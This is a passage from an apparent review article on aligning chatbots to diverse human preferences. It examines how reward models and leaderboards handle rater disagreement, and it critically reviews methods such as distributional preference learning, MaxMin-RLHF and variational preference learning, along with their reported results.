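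Profession also had little effect on prediction. By a rough calculation, including it improved log loss by less than 0.002 per vote, while in baseball the Bradley-Terry model improved on a coin toss by 0.017 per game. The test appears to treat votes as independent, so a few active engineers with unusual tastes could make the whole profession look different.

Even a paid panel that matches the census can ask different questions from everyday users. HUMAINE's participants mostly asked for information, and only 2.4% of their conversations were about technical assistance. PRISM's participants discussed abortion and religion because the instructions encouraged controversial subjects.

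### Disagreement within groups and false differences between them

If everyone in the reweighting example had a fixed preference, a younger and an older person would disagree 52% of the time, and two younger people 48% of the time. Ranking separately for each age group would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that judgments can vary within a nominal group, so knowing a rater's age can't replace a second vote.

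Recording more traits also creates more chances to find differences that aren't real. HUMAINE's 22 strata and 378 pairs of chatbots give 8,316 group results for each question. If all groups had the same preferences, separate tests at the 5% level would still flag about 400 of these results as differences. Partial pooling reduces this risk, as do the corrections in the trees that split raters by traits.

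In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted which topics people raised in their prompts. They found that 11% of the effects were significant at the 1% level, about eleven times as many as chance alone would produce. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. Roughly one in eleven of the significant effects is still probably a false positive.

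The risk is greater when researchers highlight the most extreme results. Khalaf and colleagues list the five pairs of chatbots, out of 253, on which Arena users writing in different languages disagreed most. For one of those pairs, the preference attributed to people writing in Chinese is based on five votes.

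## Experiments with reward models trained on conflicting preferences

A leaderboard that averages over its raters misleads some of its readers. A reward model that averages over its raters affects everyone who uses the chatbot, because developers train the chatbot to produce the answers that score highest. Researchers have tested whether reward models can detect disagreement, and whether other training methods serve conflicting groups better. Most of these experiments used small language models, and in many of them a program supplied the votes.

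### Predicting a spread of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. In 2023, *Distributional Preference Learning* proposed predicting a range of scores instead. In one version, the scores for response *a* follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$, and the chance that *a* beats *b* is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

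where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A response whose results are hard to predict gets a large variance. A second, categorical version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores. Either version gives a measure for the whole dataset:

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores}+\text{average variance within responses}} .$$

A low value means that something other than the text of the responses had a large influence on the votes.

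Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the votes, raters had followed an instruction to pick the more helpful response, and for the other half, an instruction to pick the less harmful one. The reward models' input did not include the instruction.

| Votes used for training | *r*², normal version | *r*², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
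| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The mixed votes have the lowest *r*² in both versions. If noise were the only cause, we would expect them to fall between the other two rows, so the method detected the conflict between the instructions. But no fixed value of *r*² indicates disagreement. The categorical version gave 0.53 for harmlessness votes alone, the same as the normal version gave for the mixture, and an analyst with a single dataset would have nothing to compare it with. The method also uses anonymous votes, so it would return the same spread for the office with inconsistent coffee drinkers and the one with two fixed camps.

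The conflict had practical consequences. The researchers collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they paired a harmful answer with a safe one and checked which answer each reward model scored higher.

| Training votes and scoring | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with helpfulness votes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, one score | 52% | 73% |
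| Harmlessness, one score | 4% | 50% |
| Both, one score | 25% | 68% |
| Both, cautious score, normal version | 20% | 66% |
| Both, cautious score, categorical version | 13% | 66% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of a response's predicted range, so a response scores well only if nearly all of its range is high. In the categorical version, using this score roughly halved the rate of harmful choices and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. A developer who knows which instruction each rater followed could instead train two reward models and decide openly how to combine them.

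### Why raters disagree about answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues' raters disagreed partly because they had different instructions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied raters who had the same instructions, using two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight.

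The researchers read samples of these contested pairs and listed the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
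| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The causes are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the text and did not ask the raters. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other when they labelled the same pairs independently, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6 out of 1.

A split vote is weak evidence of lasting disagreement. If four identical raters each pick the better answer 80% of the time, they will split on 59% of pairs. Stronger evidence comes from the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, since people who are nearly indifferent should seldom report strong preferences. But no rater judged the same pair twice, so we can't tell whether they would disagree again.

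### How reward models score contested pairs

Developers often reduce several raters' votes to a majority label before training, which hides their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and on all the individual votes, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One of the reward models predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. It put the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, and 0.86 apart when most called a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

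A small gap in scores therefore doesn't reveal a contested pair. If we take one pair on which raters strongly disagreed and one on which they agreed, and guess that the pair with the smaller gap is the contested one, we are right 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the reward model. This is slightly worse than chance. Training on all the votes made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the normal-distribution version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method. It identified the contested pair 55% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but it matched only 53% and 57% of individual votes, while ordinary reward models matched about 66% and 68%. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, identified the contested pair 62% and 58% of the time and matched as many votes as the ordinary models. A version that predicted the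 full range of HelpSteer2 scores identified the contested pair 65% of the time, but its accuracy was about two points lower. These methods can help researchers choose pairs to inspect, but they are wrong more than a third of the time, which is too often to rely on them for deciding which votes to trust.

Language models that compare answers have the same problem. On MultiPref, one such model picked a winner in 74% of the pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of the pairs where they agreed on a winner. When raters disagreed about whether the chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the model chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A benchmark that uses such a model will mark down a chatbot for refusing even when many people would want it to refuse.

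Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a noise level for each prompt and require a bigger gap in scores when a rater's preference was strong. Their best version beat ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, in 65% to 68% of comparisons judged by a reward model that gives each answer one score. The result suggests better answers on average, but it doesn't show whether raters who disagree with those scores would prefer the answers. The method also has no term for individual raters.

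### Repairs and the information they need

Other methods try to represent the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models whose preferences split the way the raters' do. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) looks for groups of raters and trains the model for the group that it serves worst. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the reward score to each user. The table adds three methods from papers discussed earlier.

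| Method | Information needed | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and colleagues | Several votes on each pair, which can be anonymous | A weighted set of reward models |
| Shirali and colleagues | Two votes from each rater | One chatbot, trained approximately for average utility |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Several votes from each rater | One chatbot, trained for the worst-off group |
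| Chidambaram and colleagues | Several votes from each rater, or choices among three answers | A chatbot for each group, or one combined chatbot |
| Poddar and colleagues | A few votes from each user, including new ones | A separate score for each user |
| Brodkey and colleagues | One vote from each rater, and recorded traits | Different answers for different groups |

### Matching the split without identifying raters

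Halpern and colleagues call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if the share of models preferring each answer in a pair matches the share of raters who do. For the coffee office with two camps, two models weighted 60% and 40% would be enough. Many different populations could produce the same anonymous votes, so the researchers look for any set that matches and don't claim its members correspond to real groups.

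Each new reward model in the set is trained on the error that the earlier ones leave. The tests used four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 votes per pair, although one dataset used other models' scores in place of raters. On new prompts, sets of only two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always gives one answer its full weight.

That baseline, which gives the majority's answer 100%, is easy to beat. On a pair that splits 63 to 37, the average majority in MultiPref, its squared error is 0.137, while predicting 50% for every pair would give an error of 0.017 on this one. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts percentages, so the comparison doesn't show that several models predict votes better than one. The comparison is more relevant to a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer, since that chatbot ignores the other 37%.

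The researchers also prove that removing models with extreme views reduces calibration only slightly. They define an outlier as a model that disagrees with raters much more often than the best single model does. If 90% of raters always agree with each other and 10% always want the opposite, the minority's model disagrees with 90% of votes and the majority's with 10%. The minority's model could then count as an outlier, so this safeguard could remove the model of a small group that the method is supposed to represent.

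### Corrections from linked votes

Shirali and colleagues keep a single chatbot but try to train it for average utility. Their approximate correction to DPO uses a second vote from the same rater, which gives some information about how much raters differ. The correction can't always work, because two votes per rater aren't always enough to rank options by average utility, as we saw earlier.

They also consider a dataset in which every type of rater votes on every pair. A training loss that uses only unanimous votes then leads to the right answer with unlimited data. To see why, suppose the types are equally common and type *u* prefers A to B by $\Delta_u$ logits. Then

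$$\frac{P(\text{all types pick A})}{P(\text{all types pick B})}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u},$$

so unanimous votes favor the option with the higher average utility. If one type prefers A by 1 logit and another prefers B by 4, both pick B about 20 times as often as both pick A. But they agree on only 28% of occasions, so the method discards the other 72% of the data, and more types would usually make this worse. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the discarded votes and still be right in the limit. They conclude that avoiding the waste requires a separate reward model for each type, which costs more to train and store.

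### A minority's loss can disappear in the average

Chakraborty and colleagues show how a single reward model's fit to a minority's preferences changes as the minority shrinks. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters, told each group to prefer different things, and varied the ratio of the groups in the training votes. The last column is a new calculation from their results that weights each group by its share of the raters.

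| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's votes less accurately than a coin toss would. Its accuracy over all raters is the same as at 1 to 1 because few raters belong to the minority, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not see the problem.

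The proposed fix, MaxMin-RLHF, first uses a form of the EM algorithm to assign each rater to a single group and train a reward model for each group. It then trains the chatbot by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest average score and improving the answers for that group. With 60 simulated raters in two equal groups, the EM algorithm placed everyone correctly after four rounds.

The researchers then used GPT-4 to compare the trained chatbots' answers to 50 prompts with the original language model's answers. On three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% of these comparisons by the minority's standards, while a chatbot trained on one reward model with a 10 to 1 majority won 45% to 46%. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have trained on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a chatbot whose single reward model also trained on equal groups. That chatbot won 52% to 54%. With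 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the remaining advantage of two to eight points could be chance.

In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated votes favored positive reviews and 20% favored short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. The method could satisfy both groups because a review can be both positive and short. This would not be possible if one group wanted long reviews and the other short ones.

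Another problem with the objective, mentioned earlier, is that votes don't determine the constant added to each group's scores, and that constant can change which group appears worst off. *MPO* (2025) raises the practical objections that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

### When one model does about as well

Chidambaram and colleagues adapted DPO to a mixture of rater types, using EM to train a separate language model for each type. They tested it on 1,500 simulated users whose answers followed opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer.

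| Country, share of users | One model | EM groups | Separate models for known countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia, 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico, 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan, 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

Weighting the countries by their shares gives 73.9% for one model, 74.2% for the EM groups and 74.8% for known countries. Even knowing each user's country would have added less than one percentage point. Britain, the smallest group, gained about three points from EM, while Indonesia lost nearly two. The EM results have a small advantage because the researchers used the test data to choose the best model for each country.

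They report larger gains in reward margin, which is how far a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. A model can widen this margin by becoming more confident without getting more answers right. The EM models had wider margins than the models for known countries, even though their overall accuracy was slightly lower.

When users had to share one chatbot, the worst group's regret was 3.18 with ordinary DPO and 1.73 with a version that minimized the largest regret. So two models can have nearly the same average accuracy even though one serves some group noticeably worse, at least according to the fitted models' scores.

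A second test used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, with only one answer from each user. Ordinary DPO correctly predicted the two opposed groups' choices 53% and 51% of the time. EM reached 52% and 55% with pairwise votes, and 58% for both groups with choices among three options, still below the 76% and 77% reached by models trained on known groups. The gain from three-way choices fits the theorem that they contain information pairwise votes lack, but a choice among three options also generally gives more information per user, which may explain part of the gain.

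### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning avoids choosing a number of groups. An encoder, which is a neural network, reads a few of a user's votes and produces a probability distribution *q* over a short list of numbers, *z*, that represents the user's tastes. The reward model then scores each response using both the text and *z*. Training maximizes

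$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\!\left[\log P(\text{votes}\mid z)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q(z\mid\text{votes})\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's votes. The second penalizes the encoder for moving far from a standard distribution *p*, which discourages it from memorizing individual votes. The method can adapt to a new user only after that user casts a few votes. The researchers also use the uncertainty in *z* to choose the most informative questions. They reported predicting rewards 10% to 25% better than earlier methods, including Siththaranjan and colleagues'. According to Zhang and colleagues, the conflicting users in this work were simulated.

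*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) retested the method and found that it can fail without warning. The tests used a simple dataset in which users preferred different pets, and harder data with varied prompts and two or four types of user. On the pet data, *z* separated the types. On the harder data, all the users merged into one cluster, and the method became an ordinary reward model with one score per answer.

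Kim and Kim check for this by reversing all of a user's votes, which should change *z* because the reversed user has opposite tastes. On the pet data, the average *z* changed sign with a language model of 3 billion parameters but hardly changed with one of 8 billion. They suggest that a powerful reward model can predict votes well enough from the text alone, so using *z* improves its predictions little during training, and ignoring *z* also removes the penalty in the second term. To address this, they train the encoder to give opposite values for opposite votes. They report that this reduces the problem and improves predictions, again with constructed types of user.

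### Artificial and natural groups

Simulated groups are useful for testing an algorithm because the researchers know the right answer. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated 60 raters from two sets of instructions, and the algorithm looked for two groups. It recovered them, which shows that it can find groups like these, but not that people form such groups.

The poll-based users are only partly more realistic. The proportions come from real surveys, but a simulated Mexican answers each question at random according to the national percentages. A simulated Mexican who supports using the army against drug traffickers is therefore no more likely than the others to hold any related opinion. Real people's opinions tend to be correlated, so the simulation removes the disagreement within countries that a method like this might find.

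The causes of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest that a person may want a short answer about a gift and a long one about quantum mechanics, and may agree with one set of people about length and another about refusals. Sorting raters into a few fixed types would describe such people badly. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason not to group raters, although their method then gives a user no guidance on which of its reward models to choose.

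Brodkey and colleagues' 2026 experiments allow a rough comparison between human and artificial ratings. Besides collecting the coffee ratings described earlier, Brodkey and colleagues had a language model rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The table shows average distortion in the worst-served group; a distortion of 1 means no loss.

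| Method | Coffee, human ratings | Sky, ratings by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Different lotteries for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One lottery from Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Using group membership reduced distortion by 0.20 with human ratings and by 0.30 with artificial ones. The products also differed, so we can't attribute the larger gain to the personas alone. Two of the six answers about the sky were wrong, which helps explain why serving every answer equally often did so badly there. With the coffees, using one lottery for everybody left several groups worse off than serving every coffee equally often. The simulated votes followed real people's ratings, so this harm to minorities is harder to dismiss as an artifact of invented groups.
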